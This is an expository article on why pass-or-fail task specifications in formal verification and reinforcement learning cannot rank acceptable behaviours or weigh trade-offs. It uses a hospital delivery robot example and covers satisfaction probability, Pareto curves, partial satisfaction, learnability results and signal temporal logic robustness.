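# Limits of Boolean task specifications: degrees of satisfaction and trade-offs among acceptable behaviours

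## What a pass-or-fail specification says and what it leaves out

A task specification describes what an artificial agent, such as a robot or a computer program, should do. A Boolean, or pass-or-fail, specification is one that every complete record of the agent's behaviour either satisfies or violates. Such specifications come from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that systems meet their requirements. Researchers in robotics and in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial, error and numerical reward) now also use them to state tasks.

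A pass-or-fail verdict carries little information. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) argue in *Formally Reasoning About Quality* that ways of satisfying a specification differ in quality and that a verification procedure should report the difference, whereas the traditional view, in their words, is that "Correctness is Boolean". Kupferman (2022) writes in *Multi-Valued Reasoning about Reactive Systems* that a growing number of verification researchers have since moved from Boolean to many-valued specifications.

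### Traces, policies and rewards

The usual mathematical model of an agent that acts under uncertainty is the Markov decision process. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines it with six parts: a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a probability distribution over starting states, a reward function *R*, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. For a delivery robot, a state might hold the robot's position, the positions of the people nearby and the time.

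A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An agent that follows a policy produces a trace, which many papers call a trajectory. This is the complete sequence of its states and actions, *s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁ and so on. The same policy can produce a different trace each time because, for example, a door sticks or someone steps out of a side room. In an uncertain environment, a policy therefore corresponds to a probability distribution over traces.

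The reward function attaches a number to each step from one state to the next. The return of a trace is the discounted sum of these numbers,

*R*(*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁) + γ*R*(*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂) + γ²*R*(*s*₂, *a*₂, *s*₃) + …

and the standard aim in reinforcement learning is a policy with the highest expected return. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third of its face value. A reward function of this type is Markovian, which means that it depends only on the most recent step and takes no account of how the agent got there.

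A Boolean specification applies to the whole trace. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, treat it as a reward that takes only two values and may depend on history. In their formal definition, a specification φ is a subset of all the traces of some fixed length. They use the same symbol for the function that picks the subset out:

φ(ξ) = 1 if the trace ξ is in φ, and φ(ξ) = 0 otherwise.

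The set and the function contain the same information. In one example, a robot must reach a charging tile without touching lava, and if it has stepped in water, it must cross a drying tile before it charges. Whether the robot may charge depends on where it has been, so a reward based only on the latest step cannot express the rule if the state records only position.

Nobody writes such a set out trace by trace. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) therefore defines a task specification as a finite description of a set for which one can readily compute whether a given behaviour belongs to it. Temporal logics are formal languages for descriptions of this sort. The best known, linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for the verification of programs, adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Three of them matter most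 here:

- "Always": the robot always stays out of the operating theatre. One step inside, at any moment, violates the formula.
- "Eventually": the robot eventually returns to its dock. Plain "eventually" has no deadline, and a return next week satisfies it, so a designer who wants promptness must add a time limit.
- "Until": the robot keeps its lid locked until it reaches the recipient. The standard operator also requires that the robot does reach the recipient.

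A formula's language is the set of traces that satisfy it. To require both of two tasks, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues take the minimum of the two 0/1 values, so a trace scores 1 only if it satisfies both. To require at least one, they take the maximum.

### Four runs of a delivery robot

Consider a robot that carries supplies along a hospital corridor. It must arrive within 60 seconds, and it must never come nearer than 1.0 m to a person. If *T* is the arrival time of a trace and *d* the closest distance to anyone along the way, then φ = 1 when *T* ≤ 60 s and *d* ≥ 1.0 m, and φ = 0 in every other case. Four runs give these results:

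| Run | Arrival time | Closest distance to a person | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 s | 1.1 m | pass |
| B | 55 s | 2.0 m | pass |
| C | 62 s | 2.0 m | fail |
| D | 40 s | 0.2 m | fail |

Runs C and D both score 0. C kept well clear of everyone but was two seconds late, while D was on time but passed within 20 cm of somebody. Few hospital managers would treat these failures as the same. They get the same score because "and" takes the minimum of the two requirements' values, which is 0 whichever requirement fails. The score doesn't distinguish degrees of failure, so a robot that never left its dock would also score 0.

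*Weighted Modal Transition Systems* (2012) contains the same complaint about checking an implementation against a design with time limits. Either a small deviation or a large one can reverse a Boolean answer, and the answer does not show which occurred. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give an example from reinforcement learning, a small grid with one goal square and one square on fire. If the task is only "reach the goal as quickly as possible", an agent that walks into the fire and an agent that stands still forever have both simply failed to do the best thing. Abel and colleagues want an account of tasks that can distinguish the two. They point out that a set of acceptable policies is a special case of an ordering over policies, with only two classes.

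Physical experiments have the same limitation. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) tested eight navigation controllers on a wheeled robot among real people, in eight scenarios with five repetitions each. Of the 320 runs, 42 failed: 24 exceeded a 60-second limit, 8 ended in a collision with the surroundings, 7 in a collision with a person, and 3 in a fault of the navigation software. A timeout and a collision with a person lower the success rate equally, so only the separate breakdown of failures distinguishes them.

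Averaging over many runs does not recover the difference. Subramani and colleagues rank policies under a temporal-logic formula φ by its expected value, which is the probability that the policy produces a trace satisfying the specification. A policy that yields run A nine times in ten and run C otherwise has a satisfaction probability of 0.9, and the probability is the same if run D replaces run C.

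The verdict does not show which of the passing runs is preferable. A arrived 15 seconds sooner than B but came 0.9 m closer to people. A entered someone's personal zone (0.45 to 1.2 m), while B kept to the social zone (1.2 to 3.6 m), according to the distance zones of the anthropologist Edward Hall, which Trepella and colleagues use. A would be better for a ward waiting for blood, and B would probably be better for a ward where patients are learning to walk again. Leaving out the preference is harmless if the designer does not mind which run happens, but the formula is the same if the designer has a preference and never wrote it down.

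Almagor and colleagues give the example of a server that must eventually answer every request with a grant or a denial. The server satisfies this specification whether it grants requests promptly, denies them after long waits, or receives none during a session.

Two of the robot controllers tested in *RESONATE* differ much as A and B do. Both were among the five of eight controllers that succeeded in every run of a scenario where the robot has to overtake a person walking ahead of it. A classical planner with an added penalty for the space around people took 12.33 seconds on average, with an average minimum distance of 0.37 m to the nearest person. A controller that steers by simulated forces of attraction and repulsion took 13.97 seconds and kept 0.92 m. Participants gave the second a somewhat higher overall rating, 3.80 against 3.35 on a five-point scale. The success rate, 100% for both,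 does not reflect these differences in time, distance and rating. With so few runs, the differences in distance in this scenario were not statistically significant, so the figures are better read as an illustration than as a ranking.

Some evaluators also grade behaviour among the runs that pass. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) uses success, collision and timeout rates to measure whether the robot does its job, and applies a second group of measures, such as the time it spends close to people, only to successful episodes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, who advocate Boolean specifications, concede that a Boolean reward cannot encode an aim such as "run as fast as possible", though they add that one can often recast such an aim as a pass-or-fail task in an uncertain environment.

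The specification also leaves out trade-offs between the requirements, which matter when the robot cannot meet both. Suppose a bed blocks the corridor with a nurse beside it. The robot can wait for the bed to move, which gives run C, or squeeze past the nurse, which gives run D. Both runs score 0, so maximising φ does not favour either. Knowing how badly each run fails would help, but somebody must still decide how many seconds of delay a metre of clearance is worth, or that no delay, however long, justifies passing so close to the nurse.

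Rewriting the formula works poorly as a remedy. A deadline of 65 seconds would let C pass, but it would also pass a robot that needlessly takes 62 seconds in an empty corridor. Joining the two requirements with "or" is worse, because D would then pass just for being on time. The designer wants a fallback, an outcome that is acceptable only because the better one is out of reach. Abel and colleagues mention a task of this form, which is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or just get to a subgoal in under twenty. They treat it as an ordering over traces, whereas a Boolean "or" would make the subgoal as good as the goal.

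Conflicts of this sort are common once people share the space. *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) describes a museum guide robot with several "always" requirements, including one against entering a narrow passage while someone is in it. The paper treats such requirements as soft and defines a value for partial satisfaction, so designers can compare systems that fall short. In the narrow-turn scenario of *RESONATE*, the controller with the largest average minimum distance, 0.83 m, completed only one of five runs because it stopped at the corner just as a pedestrian appeared. A simpler version of the same planner completed all five, with an average minimum distance of 0.36 m. All eight controllers averaged less than 1.0 m in this scenario, so each would have broken the hospital robot's distance rule at least once.

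### Wrong specifications and coarse ones

These omissions make a specification coarse, meaning that it accepts the right set of behaviours but does not rank them. The hospital's formula is coarse because it correctly accepts runs A and B and rejects C and D, but does not rank A against B. A more familiar fault is a wrong specification, which here means one that accepts bad behaviour. If the designer of the delivery robot had forgotten the distance requirement, run D would pass, and adding the requirement would fix the specification.

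*Semantic Guidance and Feedback for the Construction of Specifications and Implementations* (2013) divides a program's possible behaviours into good, bad and "don't care". A specification is under-constrained if some bad behaviour satisfies it, over-constrained if some good behaviour violates it, and accurate if it has neither fault. An accurate specification can still be coarse, and tightening the formula does not solve this. If the designer prefers run B and raises the minimum distance to 1.5 m, run A fails although it was acceptable, so the accurate specification becomes over-constrained.

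Software tests show both faults. A test suite works as a Boolean specification for a change to a program: the change passes if every test passes. In *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents repair security vulnerabilities, an expert judged 8 of 100 test-passing repairs incomplete. The tests were wrong in those eight cases because they accepted code that did not fully fix the vulnerability. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of longer software projects, describes agent-written changes that pass all the tests but put code in the wrong place and make later work harder. If the project prefers maintainable code but doesn't require it, the tests are coarse. In another of the benchmark's cases, the tests were wrong because they accepted a change that broke an interface the written requirements demanded. They passed only because a fallback elsewhere happened to catch the error. Telling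 the two faults apart requires knowing what the designer requires and what the designer only prefers, which the test results don't show.

### Four responses

Robot evaluators have added measures because pass-or-fail success is too coarse. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) traces a move from success metrics (whether the robot did its task) to quality metrics (how well it did it) and then to social metrics (how it affected the people around it). It reports that the field has trouble agreeing on how to combine these into a single metric. An agent that has to choose between actions needs a way to combine them or a reason not to.

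Researchers have proposed four ways to address the limits of pass-or-fail specifications. Designers can keep the specification Boolean and rank policies by how often they satisfy it. They can also attach a number to satisfaction. This number can be a measured margin, such as the 0.1 m by which run A clears the distance requirement, or a grade that the designer chooses. A third option is to rank outcomes by priority, for instance by ranking every run that keeps its distance above every run that does not, without specifying how much better it is. Finally, designers can pair the logical specification with a learned reward, which is a scoring function fitted to human comparisons, ratings or demonstrations.

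## Keeping the specification Boolean and ranking policies by how often they satisfy it

A designer can treat every trace as either a pass or a fail and compare policies by how likely they are to produce a pass. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues defend this approach, calling Boolean specifications that may depend on history "a powerful, flexible, and easily transferable formalism" for describing tasks. They argue that the usual alternative, a numerical reward on each step, is poorly suited to requirements about the past, tasks built out of sub-tasks, and small changes in the environment.

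### History, composition and transfer

Whether the charging robot has followed the rule to dry itself after stepping in water depends on its history. A designer can make the rule Markovian by storing that history in the state, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the length of the history. On a grid of 25 squares, ten moves in four directions allow 25 × 4¹⁰ histories, or about 26 million. With a logical specification, the state needs to include only the part of the history that matters to the rule. The drying rule needs two bits, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has recharged while wet, which gives 100 states for the 25 squares.

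This is a good argument for giving the agent a memory, but not an argument for using 0/1 values instead of numbers. Once the two bits are part of the state, a designer can attach any reward to them. The arguments from composition and transfer are more relevant to the choice between 0/1 values and numbers.

Boolean specifications combine by fixed rules. Besides "and" and "or", Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give a rule for conditional tasks, max(1 − φ_A, φ_B), which is 0 only when the agent does A without doing B. There is no agreed equivalent for rewards. Suppose one engineer gives 10 points for charging and another takes off 4 for each contact with lava. Adding the two rewards makes charging worth up to two contacts with lava, an exchange rate that neither engineer chose. The outcome of such a sum depends on the relative scales of the rewards and on the discount factor, and people are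 poor at predicting it. Combining two Boolean specifications with "and" does not require an exchange rate.

Their example of failed transfer uses a small gridworld with lava and several charging tiles. They fitted a reward to demonstrations of the task "recharge and avoid lava" using maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for recovering a reward function from observed behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent that maximised the fitted reward went round the lava and recharged. They then removed the charging tile in the top left corner without changing the reward or the discount factor. A safe route to another tile still existed, but a path through the lava now had the highest discounted sum of rewards.

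To illustrate how this can happen, suppose that reaching a charging tile gives a reward of 10, touching lava gives −1, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.69 per step. Going to a tile three steps away is worth 10 × 0.69³, or about 3.3. If that tile is removed, the agent can reach another by walking eight steps round the lava, which is worth 10 × 0.69⁸ ≈ 0.5, or by walking four steps and touching lava on the second, which is worth 10 × 0.69⁴ − 0.69² ≈ 1.8. The lava route is worth more than the detour even when the nearby tile is present, but the agent then takes neither, so its behaviour doesn't reveal this.

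Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that a different discount factor would fix the behaviour, but object that tuning it by hand defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically. A larger penalty would also work. In the invented case, a penalty of 7 is enough on any grid, because a tile one step beyond the lava is worth only 6.9 on contact with the lava. The example is therefore stronger evidence against rewards whose scale comes from demonstrations than against numerical rewards in general, since demonstrations in which nobody touches lava are compatible with both small and large penalties.

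The formula "recharge and never touch lava" needs no such adjustment. It classifies traces correctly on both grids, and an agent that maximises it takes the safe route wherever one exists. Boolean specifications transfer well between environments in which the task remains possible. If a further change removed every safe route, all traces would score 0, and a robot that walked into the lava would score the same as one that waited on dry ground.

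### Satisfaction probability

The 0/1 function allows degrees when the agent acts under uncertainty. Its expected value is the satisfaction probability, which *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses as the value of a policy (LTL is linear temporal logic). This probability ranks policies, even though all passing traces score the same. A delivery robot that arrives in time and keeps its distance on 95% of its runs ranks above one that does so on 90%. The probability has a plain meaning, which a reward total usually lacks, and a hospital can compare it with a human porter's record.

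*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) summarises a standard way to compute the best policy when the designer knows the transition probabilities. An algorithm first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the trace step by step and tracks how much of the task remains. It then pairs every state of the environment with every state of the automaton. If a finite run can complete the task, the best policy maximises the probability of reaching a pair whose automaton state means "done". Ordinary planning methods for Markov decision processes can find such a policy.

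When the transition probabilities are unknown, engineers have to estimate the satisfaction probability from runs, and each run shows only whether the specification was satisfied. Perez and colleagues use a standard statistical bound, under which an estimate within ε of the truth with confidence 1 − δ takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs. An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs, or about 300 hours of driving if each run lasts a minute. The bound is conservative, but it shows why small differences in satisfaction probability are easier to establish in a simulator or a known model than in a hospital corridor.

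### Several specifications at once

Joining all requirements by "and" gives a single probability, which doesn't show which requirement fails. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give each requirement its own probability. (Model checking automatically checks a mathematical model of a system against a logical specification.) They describe a server with two clients, each of which needs all its requests answered eventually. Raising the probability of this for one client may lower it for the other, so the designer needs to know which pairs of probabilities some policy can achieve.

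The paper's smallest example has two target states, *P*₁ and *P*₂, and three actions. Action *a*₁ reaches *P*₁ with probability 0.6 and never reaches *P*₂. Action *a*₂ reaches *P*₂ with probability 0.8 and never reaches *P*₁. Action *a*₃ reaches each with probability 0.5. The agent can also choose between actions at random. A fair coin toss between *a*₂ and *a*₃ reaches *P*₁ with probability 0.25 and *P*₂ with probability 0.65. A toss between *a*₁ and *a*₂ gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, which is worse than *a*₃ on both targets.

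A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another. The pairs of probabilities that such policies achieve form the Pareto curve, which here consists of two straight segments, from (0.6, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and from there to (0, 0.8). The example also shows a limit of the argument from composition. "And" combines specifications, but no comparable operation combines the policies that are best for each of them. The best policy for *P*₁ takes *a*₁, the best for *P*₂ takes *a*₂, and neither action helps with the other target.

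Etessami and colleagues compute achievable pairs by reducing each temporal specification to a target that the agent must reach and writing the problem as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. For fixed specifications, the time to decide whether a given pair is achievable grows polynomially with the size of the model. Computing the exact curve is harder because its number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial. They therefore approximate the curve with a set of achievable pairs. For every achievable pair, this set contains one that, when multiplied by 1 + ε, is at least as large in both values.

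A designer can also maximise one probability while keeping another above a threshold. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) studies this problem for recurrence, the requirement that an agent visit some set of states infinitely often. For example, an agent might maximise the probability that it keeps servicing a group of locations, while keeping the probability that it repeatedly returns to a charger above a threshold.

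The best policy under such a floor may have to choose at random. In one of their examples, the agent can stay where it is, which is safe, or leave, which leads to the target or to a forbidden state with equal probability. The designer requires a probability of at least 0.9 of avoiding the forbidden state. The best policy therefore leaves in 20% of runs, which gives a 10% chance of reaching the target and a 10% chance of reaching the forbidden state. No rule based only on the current state achieves this, because an agent with any fixed, nonzero chance of leaving at each step will almost surely leave eventually. The solution is a mixture of two policies, in which the agent chooses at random, once at the start, whether to always stay or always leave.

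That policy meets the floor on average over many runs, but when the agent leaves, it has a one-half chance of ending in the forbidden state. If the designer wants no single run to be that dangerous, "at least 0.9" does not express that requirement.

### Tasks that the agent cannot complete

A robot that has to visit every office in a building fails as soon as it finds one door locked. Every continuation then has satisfaction probability 0, so maximising that probability gives the robot no reason to visit the offices that are still open. *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, 2015) addresses this case for co-safe specifications, which are those that some finite run can complete for good.

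They measure progress on the automaton for the task. The distance *d*(*q*) of an automaton state *q* is 0 if the task is complete there. If completion has become impossible, it is the total number of automaton states. Otherwise

*d*(*q*) = min over successors *q*′ of [ *d*(*q*′) + 1/*n*(*q*, *q*′) ],

where *n*(*q*, *q*′) counts the combinations of true and false labels that take the automaton from *q* to *q*′. The fraction reflects an assumption that a move which more combinations can trigger is easier to bring about. Progress is the reduction in distance from one state to the next. It never counts as negative, and it counts only when the automaton cannot return to the earlier state, so an agent cannot collect it twice by going round in a circle.

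One of their formulas requires a robot to visit rooms *b* and *c* and to stay out of *a* until it has visited both. After *b*, the four label combinations that include *c* complete the task, so the distance is 1/4. From the start, two combinations complete the task in one step, both with the robot in *b* and *c* at the same time, so the initial distance is 1/2. Visiting *b* therefore earns 1/4, the drop in distance, and visiting *c* afterwards earns another 1/4. The scale depends on how the labels combine in the automaton, not on the building or the user's priorities.

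Lacerda and colleagues' method first finds the highest achievable probability of completing the task. Among the policies that reach this probability, it finds the greatest expected progress, and among those that also achieve this progress, it finds the lowest expected cost. They chose this order because an agent that maximised progress alone might choose a policy that almost always gets close to completing the task but never does, and an agent that minimised cost alone might make the task impossible as early as it could, since a failed task needs no further effort.

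They tested the method on a model of an office floor, where the robot must visit three rooms and avoid a node that might be next to a fire exit, for example. Each door is open with probability 0.9, so the best possible satisfaction probability is 0.9³, or 0.729. One direct passage leads to the forbidden node in 20% of attempts, and using it once would cut the probability of success to about 0.58, so the computed policy takes a detour. When the robot meets a closed door, it goes on to the nearest unvisited room. The expected duration is 11.8 minutes overall, 13.8 for successful runs and 6.42 for failed ones, which are shorter because closed doors leave the robot with less to do.

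Computing the policy for a combined model of 21,222 states took about nine minutes, which Lacerda and colleagues considered too slow for a model of that size. Their paper *Nested Value Iteration for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* describes another way to optimise the same three objectives in the same order.

Progress handles the unvisited rooms well, but it handles the prohibition less well because it includes no penalty for entering the forbidden node. Entering that node early would prevent the robot from making progress on the remaining rooms. But if the robot has visited two rooms and found the third one locked, it can make no more progress, so nothing in the three objectives discourages it from then parking in front of the fire exit. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2016), in *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off*, make a broader criticism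 of the distance measure this method uses. They say it suits only coverage tasks, such as visiting several regions in any order, and produces undesirable behaviour for other specifications.

Their example is a household robot that must carry dishes to the kitchen without breaking them or going through the bedroom. The direct route succeeds with probability 0.6 and breaks the dishes otherwise. The route through the bedroom always gets the dishes to the kitchen intact. The user sets a cost of 1 for treating the bedroom as if it were the permitted common room, and a cost of 10 for staying out of the kitchen and treating the task as done. The algorithm then computes the Pareto curve between the probability of completing the revised task and the expected cost of the revisions. The user can pick the bedroom route, which succeeds with probability 1 at an expected cost of 1.

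This goes beyond a Boolean specification, because a person has to supply the costs that measure how bad each violation is. Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues (2015), in *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost*, had already introduced such costs for robots in deterministic environments, because they considered the Boolean satisfaction condition a major limitation of temporal logic in robotics. The dishes example does seem to need this judgement, since the logic alone cannot determine whether a trip through the bedroom is less serious than a broken plate.

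### Speed recast as winning a race

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose replacing "run as fast as possible" with the Boolean task "win the race". If the runner has some chance of losing at every time step, maximising the probability of winning also means running as fast as possible.

The recasting works. If a runner has a chance *h* of losing at each step, a run that needs *T* steps wins with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. With *h* = 1%, a 50-step run wins with probability 0.605 and a 60-step run with probability 0.547, so the faster run ranks higher. With *h* = 0, both runs are certain to win and the specification does not distinguish them.

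The strength of the preference for speed also depends on *h*. Suppose the faster run carries a separate risk of a fall that loses the race. Saving ten steps is worth that risk as long as it stays below 1 − (1 − *h*)¹⁰:

| Chance of losing at each step | Win in 50 steps | Win in 60 steps | Largest fall risk worth taking to save 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.951 | 0.942 | 1.0% |
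| 1% | 0.605 | 0.547 | 9.6% |
| 5% | 0.077 | 0.046 | 40.1% |

The user's stated task is the same in all four rows, but a runner who should accept a 5% risk of falling when *h* is 1% should refuse it when *h* is 0.1%. The environment fixes this trade-off, so the user cannot choose it.

A preference among acceptable behaviours can sometimes be recast as a preference for satisfying a Boolean specification more often. In a real race, speed matters because a rival may finish first, so the runner should decide how much risk to take based on the rival's chances. Similarly, if a ward needs blood quickly because the patient may deteriorate, the designer can write "the blood arrives before the patient deteriorates" and let the medical facts determine the urgency. The recasting fails when the preference does not rest on a hazard. If a ward prefers the robot to keep 2 m from patients but accepts 1.1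 m, no event makes the nearer run more likely to fail.

A designer could invent a hazard for such cases, for instance by ending each run at random with a 1% chance per step. The probability of surviving *T* steps is then 0.99^*T*, which is also the value of a reward of 1 on arrival after *T* steps with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Choosing the hazard rate therefore amounts to choosing a discount factor. Each trace still either passes or fails the specification, but the preference for speed comes from a number the designer picked.

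### Policies that fail in different ways

Satisfaction probability treats all failures alike, so it can rank the more dangerous of two policies first. Suppose policy P for the hospital robot passes 90% of the time and fails only by arriving two seconds late, as in run C. Policy Q passes 92% of the time and fails only by going within 20 cm of a person, as in run D. Q ranks higher on the joint specification, but most hospitals would presumably prefer P, since under Q the robot nearly hits somebody in 8% of runs.

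Defenders of Boolean specifications can answer by splitting the formula into its two requirements and treating them as Etessami and colleagues treat the server's two clients:

| Policy | Both requirements | Clearance | Punctuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Q | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

P is now better on clearance and Q on punctuality, so neither policy dominates the other. The joint specification had settled the choice in favour of Q, but now the hospital has to add something, such as weights, to choose between them. With equal weights, Q still scores higher, by 1.92 to 1.90. P scores higher only if a percentage point of clearance counts for more than 1.25 times as much as a percentage point of punctuality.

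A floor on the probability of clearance needs no weights, but it has to be strict. If the hospital requires a clearance probability of at least 0.95 and then maximises punctuality, the best combination of P and Q is a mixture of the kind Wagner and colleagues describe, in which the robot follows P in three runs out of eight and Q in the other five. It is on time in 96.25% of runs and comes within 20 cm of someone in 5%. Only a floor of 1.00 excludes Q altogether, and in a busy corridor there may be no policy that meets it.

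Splitting the formula separates one requirement from another, but it does not distinguish degrees of failure within a requirement. A policy that is sometimes two seconds late can have the same punctuality score as one that is sometimes an hour late. The designer can split a requirement further, for instance by setting clearance thresholds at 0.2 m, 0.5 m, 1.0 m and 2.0 m, each with its own satisfaction probability. With enough thresholds, these probabilities capture the full distribution of distances. The average clearance, for example, equals the integral over all distances *x* of the probability that the robot keeps at least *x* away.

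A long list of Boolean specifications can therefore carry the same information as a measured distance, but the designer then has to weigh a separate probability for each threshold. The objection to ranking by satisfaction probability is strongest when one formula combines requirements of unequal importance. It is much weaker when all the ways to fail are about equally bad, as in a security check that has to be repeated if it misses any room.

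### Learning when the task has no deadline

So far, we have assumed that a designer can compute or estimate the satisfaction probability. Yang and colleagues prove that if an agent must instead learn its policy by trial and error, and the specification has no time limit, no learning algorithm can give a standard type of guarantee that holds in every environment.

The guarantee is called probably approximately correct, or PAC. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. Yang and colleagues show that a formula of linear temporal logic is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a trace satisfies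 it. For example, "*a* holds for two steps" is learnable, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the trap" are not.

Two environments illustrate the idea of the proof. In both, the agent starts in a state *g* with two actions. One action leads to the goal with a small probability *p*, and the other leads with the same probability to a trap the agent cannot leave. Otherwise, the agent stays in *g*. The environments differ only in which action leads to the goal. An agent that always takes the right action is certain to reach the goal, however small *p* is, because it has unlimited time. But until an agent has seen a transition out of *g*, it can only guess which action is right. The chance of seeing such a transition in *N* samples is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, and for any fixed *N*, a small enough *p* makes this chance negligible.

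From this they derive a lower bound on the number of samples,

*N* ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*).

For δ = 0.05, it gives about 230 samples when *p* is 0.01, 2,300 when *p* is 0.001, and 2.3 million when *p* is one in a million. An agent that doesn't know *p* cannot tell when it has sampled enough. Experimental results with existing learning algorithms were consistent with the theorem. As *p* fell from 0.1 to 0.001, one algorithm needed far more samples to find a near-optimal policy in 90% of attempts, and others behaved similarly.

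Discounted rewards avoid this problem because, as Perez and colleagues explain, small changes in the transition probabilities change the discounted value only slightly. Their example is the task of staying in one state forever. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance per step of leaving that state for good, the agent will eventually leave, so the satisfaction probability is 0, whereas it is 1 if the chance of leaving is zero. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, the two actions have values of about 99.99 and 100, so a learner that confuses them loses almost nothing.

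The difficulty comes from the unlimited horizon and has little to do with 0/1 values. Yang and colleagues note that average reward over an unlimited time, a numerical objective, has a similar problem. The hospital robot's specification avoids the difficulty because every run is decided within 60 seconds. The specifications of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also avoid it because they are defined over traces of fixed length. The theorem does not apply to the methods of Etessami and colleagues or of Lacerda and colleagues, which start from a known model.

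Researchers who want guarantees without a deadline have added assumptions about the environment. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) lists those in use: that the learner knows which transitions are possible, the smallest non-zero transition probability, or a figure for either how quickly the environment settles down or how long the agent takes on average to reach its target. The paper's own result uses the average time to the target and extends to games between two players who learn together.

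- Perez and colleagues assume a known recurrence time, the number of steps after which a run has very probably shown its long-run behaviour. Their algorithm treats every action that it has not tried often enough as if it led to success, which makes the agent go and try it.
- *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) assumes a known lower bound on the transition probabilities. Its guarantee concerns regret, the total shortfall against the best policy during learning, which grows more slowly than the number of episodes.
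- Wagner and colleagues assume a bound *B* on the time before the agent's behaviour settles and a lower bound *p* on certain transition probabilities. For recurrence they need on the order of 1/*p* + *B*/ε² samples for each pair of state and action, leaving aside logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid the 1/*p*.

Some of these assumptions help much more than others. Perez and colleagues show how to derive a recurrence time when the designer knows only the smallest transition probability. For ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, their formula gives a run length of about 600 billion steps. Real environments usually settle much sooner than this worst case, but a designer who relied on the formula alone could not use the guarantee. In *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) similarly objects that earlier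 algorithms with proofs of optimality need too many samples, and that it is unclear in practice how to choose the settings on which the proofs depend. Shao offers an algorithm that needs fewer samples.

Yang and colleagues list other options. An algorithm can report the best error bound it has established, though that bound may be useless. A designer can switch to a discounted version of the logic, but Perez and colleagues warn that its formulas mean something significantly different. The simplest option is to write a deadline into the specification, which makes it learnable. Anyone who knows the environment well enough to say how long the task takes on average can usually name a reasonable time limit too. The proof by Asadi and colleagues itself works by replacing the unlimited task with one that has a time limit.

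## Measuring the margin by which a specification is met or missed

A satisfaction probability reflects how often a system fails a specification, but not by how much. If the specification compares physical quantities with thresholds, engineers can measure the size of each failure directly. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, consider such measurements important because the thresholds and the models of physical systems are often estimates. A slight change to either may turn a narrow failure into a pass.

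### Signal temporal logic and its robustness value

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a temporal logic for quantities that vary over continuous time, such as speed or distance. Its simplest conditions have the form *f*(*x*) ≥ 0, where *x* is the state and *f* computes a number from it. The hospital robot's clearance condition is *d*(*t*) − 1.0 ≥ 0, where *d*(*t*) is the distance in metres to the nearest person at time *t*. Formulas combine such conditions with "and", "or", "not" and temporal operators with time intervals, such as "eventually within 60 seconds".

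Every STL formula gives an ordinary pass-or-fail verdict on a trace. It also gives a robustness value, a number that says by how much the trace satisfies or violates the formula. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, developed this value for a closely related logic, and Donzé and Maler restated it for STL. The standard rules are:

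- The value of a simple condition *f*(*x*) ≥ 0 is *f*(*x*) itself, which is the margin.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

"Until" combines these rules. The score for each moment in its interval is the smaller of the second condition's value at that moment and the first condition's lowest value up to then. The value of "until" is the largest of these scores.

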